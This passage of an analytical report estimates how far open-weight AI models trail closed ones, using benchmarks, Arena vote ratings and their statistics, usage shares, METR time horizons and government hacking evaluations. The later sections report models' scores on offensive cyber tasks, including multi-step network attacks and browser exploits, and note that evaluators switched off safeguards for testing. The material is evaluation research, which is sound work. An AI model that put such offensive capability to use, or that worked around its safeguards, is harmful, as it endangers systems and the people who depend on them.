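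PortBench alone would be a poor way to estimate how far behind in time a model is. Opus 4.8 scored barely higher than Opus 4.6, which had scored 60%, while GPT-5.5 scored 78%. A model that matched Opus 4.6 would therefore almost match Opus 4.8, and its estimated lag would depend heavily on which company's models it was compared with. GLM-5.2 also did no better than DeepSeek V4 Pro on PortBench, although CAISI considered GLM-5.2 the stronger model overall.

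CAISI may have found a shorter lag for GLM-5.2 than for V4 Pro partly because its results for GLM-5.2 include no test of abstract reasoning. Abstract reasoning carried a fifth of the weight in the evaluation of V4 Pro, which did badly on it. The two-month difference between the reports therefore doesn't establish that open-weight models caught up by that much.

### Can outsiders trust CAISI's numbers?

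CAISI's parent department has an interest in the success of American companies, and outsiders cannot rerun PortBench. On Hacker News, a forum for programmers, the user ollin offered two interpretations of the V4 Pro results. The charitable one was that DeepSeek had tuned its model for public tests and that it was less capable elsewhere. The other was that the American government had found American models to be best on tests that only it could run. A tester who fixes faults in the setup for some models but overlooks them for others can bias the result without fabricating anything. Ollin would not have been surprised if a Chinese evaluation had reached the opposite conclusion.

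CAISI's main defence is that it chose its tests in advance instead of picking them by their results. It also ran DeepSeek's weights on its own servers with the developer's recommended settings, and reproduced the published GPQA Diamond score to rule out configuration errors. For GLM-5.2, it reproduced two of Z.ai's scores and used Z.ai's prompt for the mathematics tests, after finding that scores were 5 to 10% lower without it.

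These checks are good evidence that the models were working properly, but they do not cover the disputed part. GPQA Diamond consists of multiple-choice questions, whereas PortBench requires a model to use tools over many steps. CAISI gave every model the same simple harness and the same limit on tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. That is fair in one sense, but a model that needs more tokens, or that its developer trained for a different harness, will do worse than it could. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably for reasons like these.

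Fixing the suite in advance prevents CAISI from dropping tests on which V4 Pro did well, but CAISI could still choose kinds of test that it already knew to be hard for Chinese models. The suite has also changed from one report to the next. CAISI is not always open about its comparisons, either. When it and its British counterpart tested Kimi K3's hacking ability in July, they compared the model with leading American ones that they did not name, as Shen (2026) noted in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

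Even so, bias is unlikely to explain most of the gap. Others can try to repeat the result on the hacking challenges, which CAISI describes as public, although ollin counted them among its private tests. The independent ARC Prize Foundation wrote ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by almost exactly as much as on PortBench. Ihle's study, which did not use CAISI's results, also found a longer lag on private tests. PortBench deserves less weight than tests that several groups can run, at least until CAISI publishes the detailed description it has promised or lets an outside group run it. Publishing the tasks would settle the argument, but developers could then see them.

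### Results from the second half of 2026

Newer open-weight models' results have varied widely between kinds of work. Surge AI, which sells training data to AI developers, publishes its own tests. It may not have kept all the tasks secret, so the results are weaker evidence about contamination than PortBench's, but they are still useful because the models' developers did not write the tests. In its *DAYJOB* series, agents receive realistic assignments in finance, healthcare or tax. Another test, sudo L7, consists of 60 programming tasks that call for a senior engineer's judgement.

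| Surge AI test | Best closed model | Claude Fable 5.1 | Best of Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM 5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAYJOB: Finance | 42.5% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 36.5% | 17.0% (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |
| DAYJOB: Healthcare | 48.3% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 31.2% | 4.4% (GLM 5.3) |
| DAYJOB: Tax | 10.8% (Claude Sonnet 5.5) | 9.6% | 0.4% (GLM 5.3) |
| sudo L7 | 50.6% (Claude Sonnet 5.5) | 32.2% | 16.7% (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |
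| GDP.xlsx (spreadsheets) | 38.3% (Gemini 4 Argon) | 23.1% | 21.4% (GLM 5.3) |

The healthcare, tax and spreadsheet rows have no result for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest of the three on the Progress Index, so they may make open-weight models look weaker than they are. In the finance and programming rows, Kimi scored only about half as much as Claude Fable 5.1, the model Raschka used to calculate Kimi's 64-day lag. In finance, Kimi also scored slightly below the older Claude Fable 5, which was available by June, so it was more than four months behind on that test when its weights came out in November.

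Closed models vary a lot too. On sudo L7, Kimi K3.1 Pro was level with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and ahead of Grok 4.7. On the spreadsheet test, GLM 5.3 came within two points of both Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. A user who compared Kimi with Gemini on difficult programming tasks might reasonably conclude that there was no lag, while one who compared it with Claude would see a very large gap.

Open-weight models do best on writing and everyday questions. When Surge AI had doctors, lawyers, engineers and other professionals grade answers to everyday requests, they rated Kimi K3 slightly below Claude Fable 5 and slightly above Fable 5.1, with overlapping margins of error. *Kimi K3 broke 90%!* (art, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 was also the first open-weight model to score above 90% on ErrataBench, a small company's test of finding and correcting errors in long English texts, and that it beat Claude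 Opus 4.8 on that test. Its predecessor, Kimi K2.6, won a programming contest built around a word puzzle, ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 (FeedBagel, *Chinese open-weights model Kimi K2.6 beats Claude, GPT-5.5, and Gemini*), but one game is weak evidence about anything broader.

Anthropic's internal hacking benchmark provides stronger evidence, because Z.ai, the developer of GLM, could hardly have trained on its questions, and Anthropic had no commercial reason to make a rival look good. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's security researchers, who tried several models on 100 tasks from the benchmark. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of trials and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded.

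## User choices: arena votes and usage shares

Users bring their own tasks to a preference arena, whereas a tester chose the tasks in advance in all the tests so far. The best-known arena is Arena, which opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. By 22 November 2026, it had collected 9.2 million votes on 427 models for its text ranking alone (Arena, 2026).

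Arena votes and usage shares reflect what people actually ask of AI, but people choose models for many reasons besides capability.

### How votes become ratings

Simply counting wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952, to allow for this. Each AI model gets a strength β, and the probability that voters prefer A's answer to B's is

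P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B).

This is the simplest item response formula again, with a second model in place of the test question. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang explain in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* that Arena estimates the strengths by logistic regression, which picks the values whose predictions best fit the recorded votes.

Arena reports the strengths on a scale borrowed from chess, on which a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. If A leads B by *D* points,

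P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

For a lead of 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is 0.56, so A wins 1/1.56, or 64%, of the votes. A 40-point lead gives A 56% of the votes, and a 400-point lead gives it 91%.

### Easy prompts hide large gaps

Two models may both answer most everyday requests well enough that voters cannot tell them apart. Votes on those requests split about evenly and bring the models' ratings closer, even if one is much better at hard requests.

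A large lead on expert prompts can almost disappear in Arena's overall ranking. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), only 5.5% of prompts count as expert-level. Suppose one model wins 90% of the votes on those prompts and 50% on all the others. Its overall share would be 0.055 × 90% + 0.945 × 50%, or 52.2%, which would give it a lead of 15 rating points. On the expert prompts alone, its lead would be 382 points. Arena has published an expert ranking since November 2025 and finds that it separates models more sharply.

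Voters also miss mistakes they don't know enough to recognize. Someone who asks about a medical or legal problem often can't tell which answer is right, and may prefer the more confident one. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that preference rankings measure how persuasive typical users find answers to typical queries, rather than how well models perform in long, consequential work. Arena has partly accepted this criticism. In June 2026 it added a ranking of AI agents based on what users do during real sessions, such as downloading files an agent has made or asking it to try again.

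### Kimi K3 in July 2026

On 16 July 2026, Moonshot AI began offering Kimi K3 through its own services and promised to release the weights on 27 July. The model ranked first in Arena's front-end coding test, where people vote on web pages built by two models. The Decoder reported its rating as 1,679, against 1,631 for Claude Fable 5 and 1,618 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Kimi K3 also entered the top ten of Arena's text ranking, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, which had been Anthropic's flagship until June.

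Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* compared these results with estimates that China was six to twelve months behind, including CAISI's estimate of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The article suggested that the US lead might have collapsed much faster than expected.

Kimi's front-end lead over Fable 5 was larger than chance would explain. *Why Kimi K3's Launch-Week Scores Need a Portability Audit* reports that Kimi's rating rested on 1,757 votes and that its margin of error did not overlap with Fable 5's. But a 48-point lead means winning only 57% of the votes, and someone looking at a finished web page cannot easily judge whether the code is secure or easy to maintain.

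Other evidence from the same weeks favored closed models. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Kimi scored about 39%, while some closed models scored close to 90%. On GDPval-AA v2, which compares models' professional work head to head, Mozilla reports that Fable 5 led Kimi by 92 points, nearly twice Kimi's lead in front-end coding. Willison noted that Kimi also trailed both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Moonshot's own benchmark results. Even Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), published within hours of the release, warned that early results might overstate Kimi's reliability in real work. Some professional users who tried Kimi still preferred Fable 5.

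By mid-November, Kimi K3 had passed Opus 4.8, a recent closed model, in Arena's text ranking, but not the best closed model of five months earlier. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news site's weekly summary of the Arena rankings, put Kimi at 1,487 points and Opus 4.8 at 1,482, which means that Kimi would win 51% of the votes between them. Voters rated Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model that Arena had listed in February, about 20 points above Opus 4.8, and so above Kimi too.

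### Where the models stood in November

Kimi K3 soon lost its first place in front-end coding. By mid-November its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was the highest-ranked Chinese model in that category, in 12th place. IT之家 reported that Kimi K3 had 1,489 points in the text ranking in early September, 18 behind the leader. On 22 November it had 1,488 points and was 39 behind, because Google had released its Gemini 4 models.

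| Model | First listed in the text ranking | Rating on 22 November 2026 | Votes Gemini 4 Carbon would win against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (closed) | November 2026 | 1,527 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 (closed) | June 2026 | 1,504 | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | February 2026 | 1,503 | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) | November 2026 | 1,502 | 54% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | July 2026 | 1,488 | 56% |
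| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open-weight) | Autumn 2026 | 1,482 | 56% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight) | April 2026 | 1,458 | 60% |

Raschka's rule can turn these ratings into a lag. The first closed model rated above Kimi K3 appears to be Opus 4.6, which Arena listed on 6 February 2026. The lag is therefore 171 days, or about five and a half months, measured to 27 July, the date Moonshot had promised for releasing K3's weights. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on the Progress Index and had no lag in front-end coding when it appeared.

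A small change in the ranking could alter the 171-day lag considerably. Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, was only two places below Kimi K3. If a few more votes had put it ahead, the lag would have been 251 days.

A larger problem is that these votes barely reflect recent progress. In early September the leader, Fable 5, was two points above Opus 4.6, so the top rating had risen by two points in seven months. In November voters rated Opus 4.6 level with Fable 5.2, which led Raschka's index of many benchmarks. No OpenAI model was in the top fifteen. Either everyday conversation no longer needs the abilities that developers have added since February, or voters cannot recognise them. In both cases, how far a model trails in this ranking is a poor guide to how far it trails in programming or research.

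The votes do show longer-term trends. The investor Tunguz (2026) charted the ratings of the best open-weight and closed models since 2023. Closed models led by a huge margin at first, the two groups stayed close for almost a year after DeepSeek released R1, and closed models pulled ahead again in 2026.

Counting months this way also assumes that a vote means the same thing from one year to the next. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, tested this with 1.26 million votes on models that had not changed between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. The same voters became harsher over time, and new voters were harsher from their first recorded vote. But among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024, when most of the votes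 were cast. Rising standards therefore affect ratings, which depend on comparisons, less than they affect verdicts such as "this model is no longer good enough".

### Private testing and unequal exposure

Developers can also work to raise their ratings. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data from about two million Arena comparisons and found that a few companies had tested many unreleased versions of their models there, then published only the best score. Meta had 27 such versions in early 2025 and Google had 10. The researchers found none from academic laboratories.

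The best score from several versions tends to be too high, even if the versions are identical, because each rating includes some luck. The best of 50 equally good versions will on average score about 2.25 standard errors above its true level. As a test, Singh and colleagues submitted the same small model twice under different names. It got 1,069 points under one name and 1,052 under the other, and models from four other companies or laboratories ranked between the two.

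Arena replied that these two scores were within the margin of error, and that private testing adds only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That figure fits a standard error of 5 points, but the error in the researchers' own experiment was about 10, which would double the boost. The researchers also published simulations with gains of 50 to 100 points. As Arena objected, those gains depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. A boost of 10 to 20 points is more believable, and still as large as the gap between Kimi K3 and the leader in September.

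Arena is right that this kind of boost fades as new votes come in. But versions of a model usually differ, and a company that picks the one Arena's voters like best keeps that advantage. Singh and colleagues also submitted two versions of a larger model, which had both done well in internal tests, and they scored 1,097 and 1,059. New votes would not remove whatever part of that difference came from voters' tastes, even if the higher-scoring version were no better at anything else.

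The researchers also found that Arena showed some companies' models far more often than others. On some days a single Google or OpenAI model took part in 34% of comparisons, while the highest share for a model from the small company Reka was 3.3%. Arena said it shows the best models more often to improve users' experience. It also disputed an early figure for the share of open models, saying the correct share was 40.9%. The published paper gives 29.7% for open-weight models and 8.9% for fully open-source ones, and the total of 38.6% is close to Arena's figure.

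More exposure in the arena gives a developer more real prompts to train on, though it does not raise a rating directly. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena-style questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that an AI model grades ArenaHard, so the gain in human votes could be smaller. Closed developers got most of the data, which probably makes open models' lag look longer in the arena. Contamination of public benchmarks may make the lag look shorter on those tests.

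Neither side was disinterested. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had submitted its own models, and Arena was defending its main product.

Arena has since fixed some of these problems. In July 2025 it improved its method of giving less weight to comparisons between models that appear very often. It now publishes a list of retired models, and marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes come in after release. But its rules as of April, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), still let developers test several anonymous versions and withdraw them. Arena has not adopted Singh and colleagues' most important recommendation, that every score should be published permanently.

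### Llama 4

Meta's Llama 4 shows how private testing can distort an estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Meta's April 2025 release announcement, quoted in Willison (2025), gave an Arena rating of 1,417 for an "experimental chat version" of the model. That score ranked second, which suggested that open-weight models had almost caught up.

People could not download that version. In a statement that Willison reproduced, Arena said Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model to please voters. When Arena tested the version Meta had released, it came 32nd, according to The Decoder (2025). Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different versions for different benchmarks, The Decoder reported.

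Arena now requires a developer that gives the public early access to a model on the site to confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the released model differs, Arena removes it from the ranking until it can retest it. By November 2026, the downloadable Llama 4 Maverick ranked 260th.

### Correcting for style

Voters tend to prefer long, well-formatted answers, so a developer can gain votes without making its model more accurate. Li and colleagues corrected for this by adding style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

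P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γz).

*z* is the difference in style between the two answers, and γ is how much that difference sways voters. For length, *z* is the difference in token counts divided by their sum. A 40-token answer against a 20-token one gives 0.33, while 520 against 500 gives 0.02. The regression estimates γ together with the models' strengths, so each strength β reflects how often a model would win if the answers had the same style.

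Response length affected votes much more than headings, lists or bold type did. Correcting for style moved small models such as GPT-4o-mini down and raised Llama 3.1 405B, then a leading open-weight model, to third place on hard prompts. In that case, style had made the open-weight lag look longer than it was.

The correction can also remove too much. A long answer may win because it explains its reasoning better, and the formula would count part of that advantage as style. Arena has since extended the method to emojis and emotional tone. In May 2026 it added two corrections for votes from a new source. One adjusts for a preference for the answer on the left, and the other for an advantage held by models from the company whose model wrote the earlier part of the conversation. None of these corrections helps with errors that voters don't notice.

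### What people use

OpenRouter passes requests to many companies' models through a single connection, so its records cover both open-weight and closed models. According to Mozilla, Google's models received the most requests there for 51 weeks, until DeepSeek overtook them on 3 August 2026. That month, eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens were open-weight, and seven of the eight were Chinese.

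OpenRouter's customers are not typical, because the service appeals to people who like to switch between models, and a company that buys only from OpenAI or Anthropic does not need it. Tokens are also an odd measure of success. Kimi K3 used 21% fewer output tokens than Kimi K2.6 on Artificial Analysis' tests, so Moonshot's share of tokens could fall if users moved to the better model and did the same work.

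*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reported in August that Fireworks, which runs open-weight models for other companies, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day. That was twice the volume OpenAI had been selling to developers in March, although the OpenAI figure was older and excluded ChatGPT.

Open-weight models can process most tokens and still earn little of the revenue. If they handled 60% of all tokens at a tenth of the price of closed models, they would receive 13% of the spending. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic, whose models are closed, has added more than $65 billion in annual revenue since it released its coding tool, Claude Code, to the general public in May 2025.

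In a survey that Mozilla published with the research firm SlashData, 79% of developers used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. Open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. When developers named the challenges they faced, 27% chose computing costs and 26% chose security, privacy or compliance. Only 17% said the models did not perform well enough, which tied for last among ten challenges. Mozilla concludes that open models lack tools rather than capability. However, Mozilla campaigns for open-source AI, and developers who think closed models are much better may never have tried to deploy an open one.

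### Why a cheaper model can lose

A small difference in reliability can outweigh a large difference in price. Willison quotes Artificial Analysis' estimate that an average task in its index costs $0.94 with Kimi K3 and $1.80 with Claude Opus 4.8, so Kimi saves $0.86 a task. If each failure wastes $20 of an employee's time, Kimi is the better buy only if its failure rate is at most 4.3 percentage points higher than Opus's. If each failure costs $1, that margin rises to 86 points.

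Buyers with the same opinion of the two models can therefore make opposite choices. One might take the cheapest model that can sort emails, while another might pay extra for a slightly better one to change a bank's software. Closed models earn most of the money, and cheap open-weight models are popular on OpenRouter, but neither fact proves how large the gap in quality is. DeepSeek V4 Flash, one of the cheapest open-weight models, was 91 points below the leader in Arena's text ranking.

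Privacy can favour either kind of model. A hospital that cannot send records to an outside company may run an open-weight model on its own computers, even if that model is a year behind. Another hospital may choose a closed service because, as Mozilla notes, such services usually have the security and privacy certifications its lawyers want. Habit and company policy also affect the choice. A team that has built its work around Claude Code has a reason to stay with Claude after another model matches it, and some employers do not allow Chinese models.

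Converting usage into a lag in months requires knowing when a closed model and an open-weight model each first did a particular job well enough. OpenRouter's totals and Mozilla's survey include neither date. Usage can also change for reasons unrelated to capability. On 16 August 2026, DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their earlier level. If customers left as a result, its share would fall even though its models were as good as before.

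## Long tasks and cybersecurity evaluations

Most benchmark questions would take a person minutes, but people now give AI agents jobs that would take a person hours. To finish such a job, a model has to plan, use tools, keep track of what it has done, and correct its own mistakes. Tests of long tasks therefore come closer to real use than short questions do. They also let testers measure the lag in time, which usage figures don't, by comparing when a closed model and an open-weight model first did the same job. On these tests, the open-weight models of 2026 trail closed ones by roughly four to eight months.

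Long tests produce few results for the money. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Each model also got ten attempts at one long attack on a simulated network, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. For each model, the short tasks could therefore use up to 875 million tokens and gave 350 results across 70 tasks, while the network attack could use up to a billion tokens and gave ten results on a single task.

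### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that studies how well AI models work on their own, summarizes a model's results on long tasks as a 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure, which uses more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and uses the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. An AI agent then attempts every task six times, which makes about 1,000 runs per model and usually takes at least a week or two.

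METR fits a curve to the results:

p = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)).

Here *t* is how long a task takes a human, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the item response formula again, with the logarithm of task length in place of difficulty. If β is 1, a model succeeds 73% of the time on tasks half as long as its horizon and 27% of the time on tasks twice as long.

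A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, and agents usually finish several times faster. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. OpenAI's GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

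METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and METR found that their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. A lag measured on METR's tasks applies to ordinary work only if messier tasks lower the performance of open-weight and closed models by about the same amount.

METR has measured few open-weight models. Its update log through May 2026 lists DeepSeek's R1 and V3, some of Alibaba's Qwen models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, all added in 2025. One obstacle is that METR needs a hosting company that runs the model correctly and does not keep the private tasks. In a separate evaluation, METR found that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were about as capable of autonomous work as the best models of late 2024, which suggests a lag of five to nine months.

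### Converting a horizon into months

Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, which makes the conversion to months simple. Suppose that the closed frontier's horizon doubles every *D* months and is now *R* times as long as the best open-weight model's. *L* months ago, the closed horizon was shorter by a factor of 2^(L/D). It equalled the open-weight model's present horizon when that factor was *R*, so

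lag = D × log₂ R.

In 2026, Mozilla fitted trend lines to METR's data and estimated that open-weight models lagged closed ones by about 4.4 months. In this fit, closed models' time horizons doubled every 5.5 months. The lag was therefore 0.8 of a doubling, which means closed models' horizons were 1.74 (2^0.8) times as long as those of open-weight models. If closed models' horizons doubled every four months instead, the same ratio would mean a lag of 3.2 months.

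Mozilla gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, and dividing by 1.74 gives about 7 hours for an open-weight model. Mozilla summarizes this as both kinds of model being able to do jobs of under eight hours and neither being able to do jobs of over twelve. On METR's curve, success falls much more gradually as tasks get longer. With the curve's slope, β, set to 1, the closed model would finish 64% of eight-hour tasks and the open-weight model 45%.

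The fit also implies that open-weight models would overtake closed ones in about eleven months if both trends continued. Open-weight horizons doubled every 3.9 months, faster than closed ones, so the lag would shrink by 1.6 months with every doubling. Little other evidence supports this, and the steep open-weight trend probably reflects how few open-weight models METR has measured. Unless Mozilla had results beyond those in METR's log, its open-weight line ends in November 2025 and the lag for 2026 is an extrapolation. METR also warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and Opus 4.6's horizon is not far below that. The estimate of 4.4 months agrees with Epoch AI's average of four, but it is much too uncertain to justify a decimal place.

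Lyptus Research measured time horizons only for hacking, using 291 tasks. The Decoder reports that the best models' horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, reaching about three hours with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex. Open models trailed by about 5.7 months, or one doubling, so they could manage tasks about half as long.

The limit on tokens made a bigger difference than the choice between open and closed models. GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with a limit of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with a limit of ten million. By the formula, that increase equals ten months of progress, nearly twice the lag. A tester who gives one group of models too few tokens could therefore double the lag or erase it.

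### Professional work

There are also tests of office work, but few give a lag in months. Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 rating points on GDPval-AA v2, which means Fable's work would win about 63% of direct comparisons. Mozilla calls this the largest rating gap among the benchmarks both models took. It lists smaller gaps on tests of programming and computer use, most of which the developers ran themselves. Kimi scored 88.3 to GPT-5.6 Sol's 88.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and 81.2 to Fable 5's 86.6 on FrontierSWE, a set of real software-engineering tickets.

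Open-weight models may struggle with long tasks partly because they have trouble finding information in long texts. An agent that has worked for hours has to look up its own earlier results in a record that can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Mozilla cites a test in which models had to retrieve several facts from a million-token text. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 41%, although Gemini is two months older.

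In October 2026 Epoch AI reported a test of whether AI could do its staff's work. Its researchers gave six leading models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research reports. Each model received about as much context as a new employee would and had one attempt at each task, without help. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra roughly tied for first, though neither reliably met Epoch's standards. The closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, and the open-weight models struggled even with those. The test is too small to estimate how many months open-weight models trail closed ones, but its result is consistent with the large gaps Surge AI found on its finance and healthcare assignments.

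Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did better than this on some long programming tasks. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that it beat every other model, open or closed, on PostTrainBench, a test of long-running coding. Its results on tests of tool use were mixed. The Decoder notes that it nearly tied with Claude Opus 4.8 on MCP-Atlas but fell well behind it on Tool-Decathlon.

### AISI's short and long hacking tests

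The most careful comparisons of short and long tasks concern hacking, because governments want to know how much time defenders have to prepare. AISI's 70 short tasks each test a particular skill and are divided into four levels of difficulty. The easiest level has 18 tasks that suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, while the hardest has eight that require at least ten years' experience.

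The simulated network, called The Last Ones, has about 20 machines, and an attack on it takes 32 steps in sequence. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. The table shows which closed models performed about as well as the two open-weight ones.

| Open-weight model | On the 70 short tasks | On the 32-step network |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, 4 months older | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, nearly 7 months older |
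| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

AISI summarised this as a lag of 4 to 7 months. It had found lags of 6 to 10 months in internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the lag in hacking seems to have shrunk. The range of 4 to 7 months describes GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag on the network was more than seven months, because it did worse there than Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the best closed models at hacking when it came out.

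AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has only a few such networks, although it got broadly similar results on the others. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled. AISI cannot tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. The networks are also easier than well-defended real ones because nobody is watching for intruders and setting off alarms carries no penalty.

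AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimate open-weight models because it made no special effort to improve their performance through prompts, tools or further training. But on the short tasks, the open-weight models still matched the same closed ones when AISI raised the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million and used its full set of 96 tasks.

Price might matter more. At the developers' list prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The price of one Opus run would therefore cover about 71 DeepSeek runs. The extra attempts would help only if some of them got past the point where the model usually stalls.

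AISI also cautions against using its result to predict the next lag. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 had caught up with the models that came just before these two.

### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

A month after GLM-5.2 came out, Kimi K3 became the best open-weight model at hacking, but it was still far behind the best closed models. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published a preliminary assessment of K3 on 23 July, before Moonshot AI had released the weights. They used The Last Ones and ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University that measures how far a model gets towards a working attack, using 41 real vulnerabilities in part of the Chrome browser. The ExploitBench rows include figures from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models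 by a wide margin*.

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Vulnerabilities exploited fully | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached on the network, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack on the network in one of its ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six or seven. Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely, and one success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If Kimi's true rate is 10%, it would need about ten attempts to be as likely to succeed at least once as the best closed models are in a single attempt.

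The two institutes did not give a lag in months, and the large gap in scores does not necessarily mean a long lag. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in hacking ability, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. Kimi K3 came out three months after Mythos Preview. An open-weight model that had caught up with every earlier release would still be far behind in score if it had not yet matched that jump.

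The institutes also switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, which normally stop users from getting help with attacks. This is the right way to compare what the models can do, but ordinary customers can't use those versions, so for them the gap on these tasks may be smaller than in the table.

The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so much better on general benchmarks than on hacking. A US government adviser had accused Moonshot AI of this practice, which here means training its model on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Because Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, those outputs would have contained little about hacking. The assessment is consistent with this explanation but does not test it, and Moonshot may instead have done less training on security. Z.ai's next model suggests that such training makes a difference. According to Axios'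 *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 by letting it practise security tasks in controlled environments.

### Epoch AI's cyber index

By October 2026, GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on a cybersecurity-only version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, placed it six to seven months behind the closed frontier. It scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). Mythos Preview, also from April, scored 165. The best closed models in October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 171.

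The lag had not necessarily lengthened since AISI's study, because AISI counted from a model's release, whereas Barry counted from October, when GLM-5.3 was no longer new. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August and planned to release the weights two weeks later. If it kept to that schedule, the lag on release day was between four and five months, since the first closed models to score higher came out in April. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) similarly treated GLM-5.3 as the arrival of Mythos-like ability in open-weight models, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

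The index combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model builds a working attack on a known weakness. Only one focuses on defence. The benchmarks include AISI's short tasks, The Last Ones and ExploitBench, so the index partly reuses the evidence already described. Epoch AI collected many of the other scores from developers' own reports. The number of attempts also varies, with some benchmarks counting only a model's average success and one, run by OpenAI, allowing sixteen attempts. Epoch AI warns that some models' scores rest on only a few tests, so an exact lag in months is unreliable when three or five points separate neighbouring models.

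### Tests by security companies

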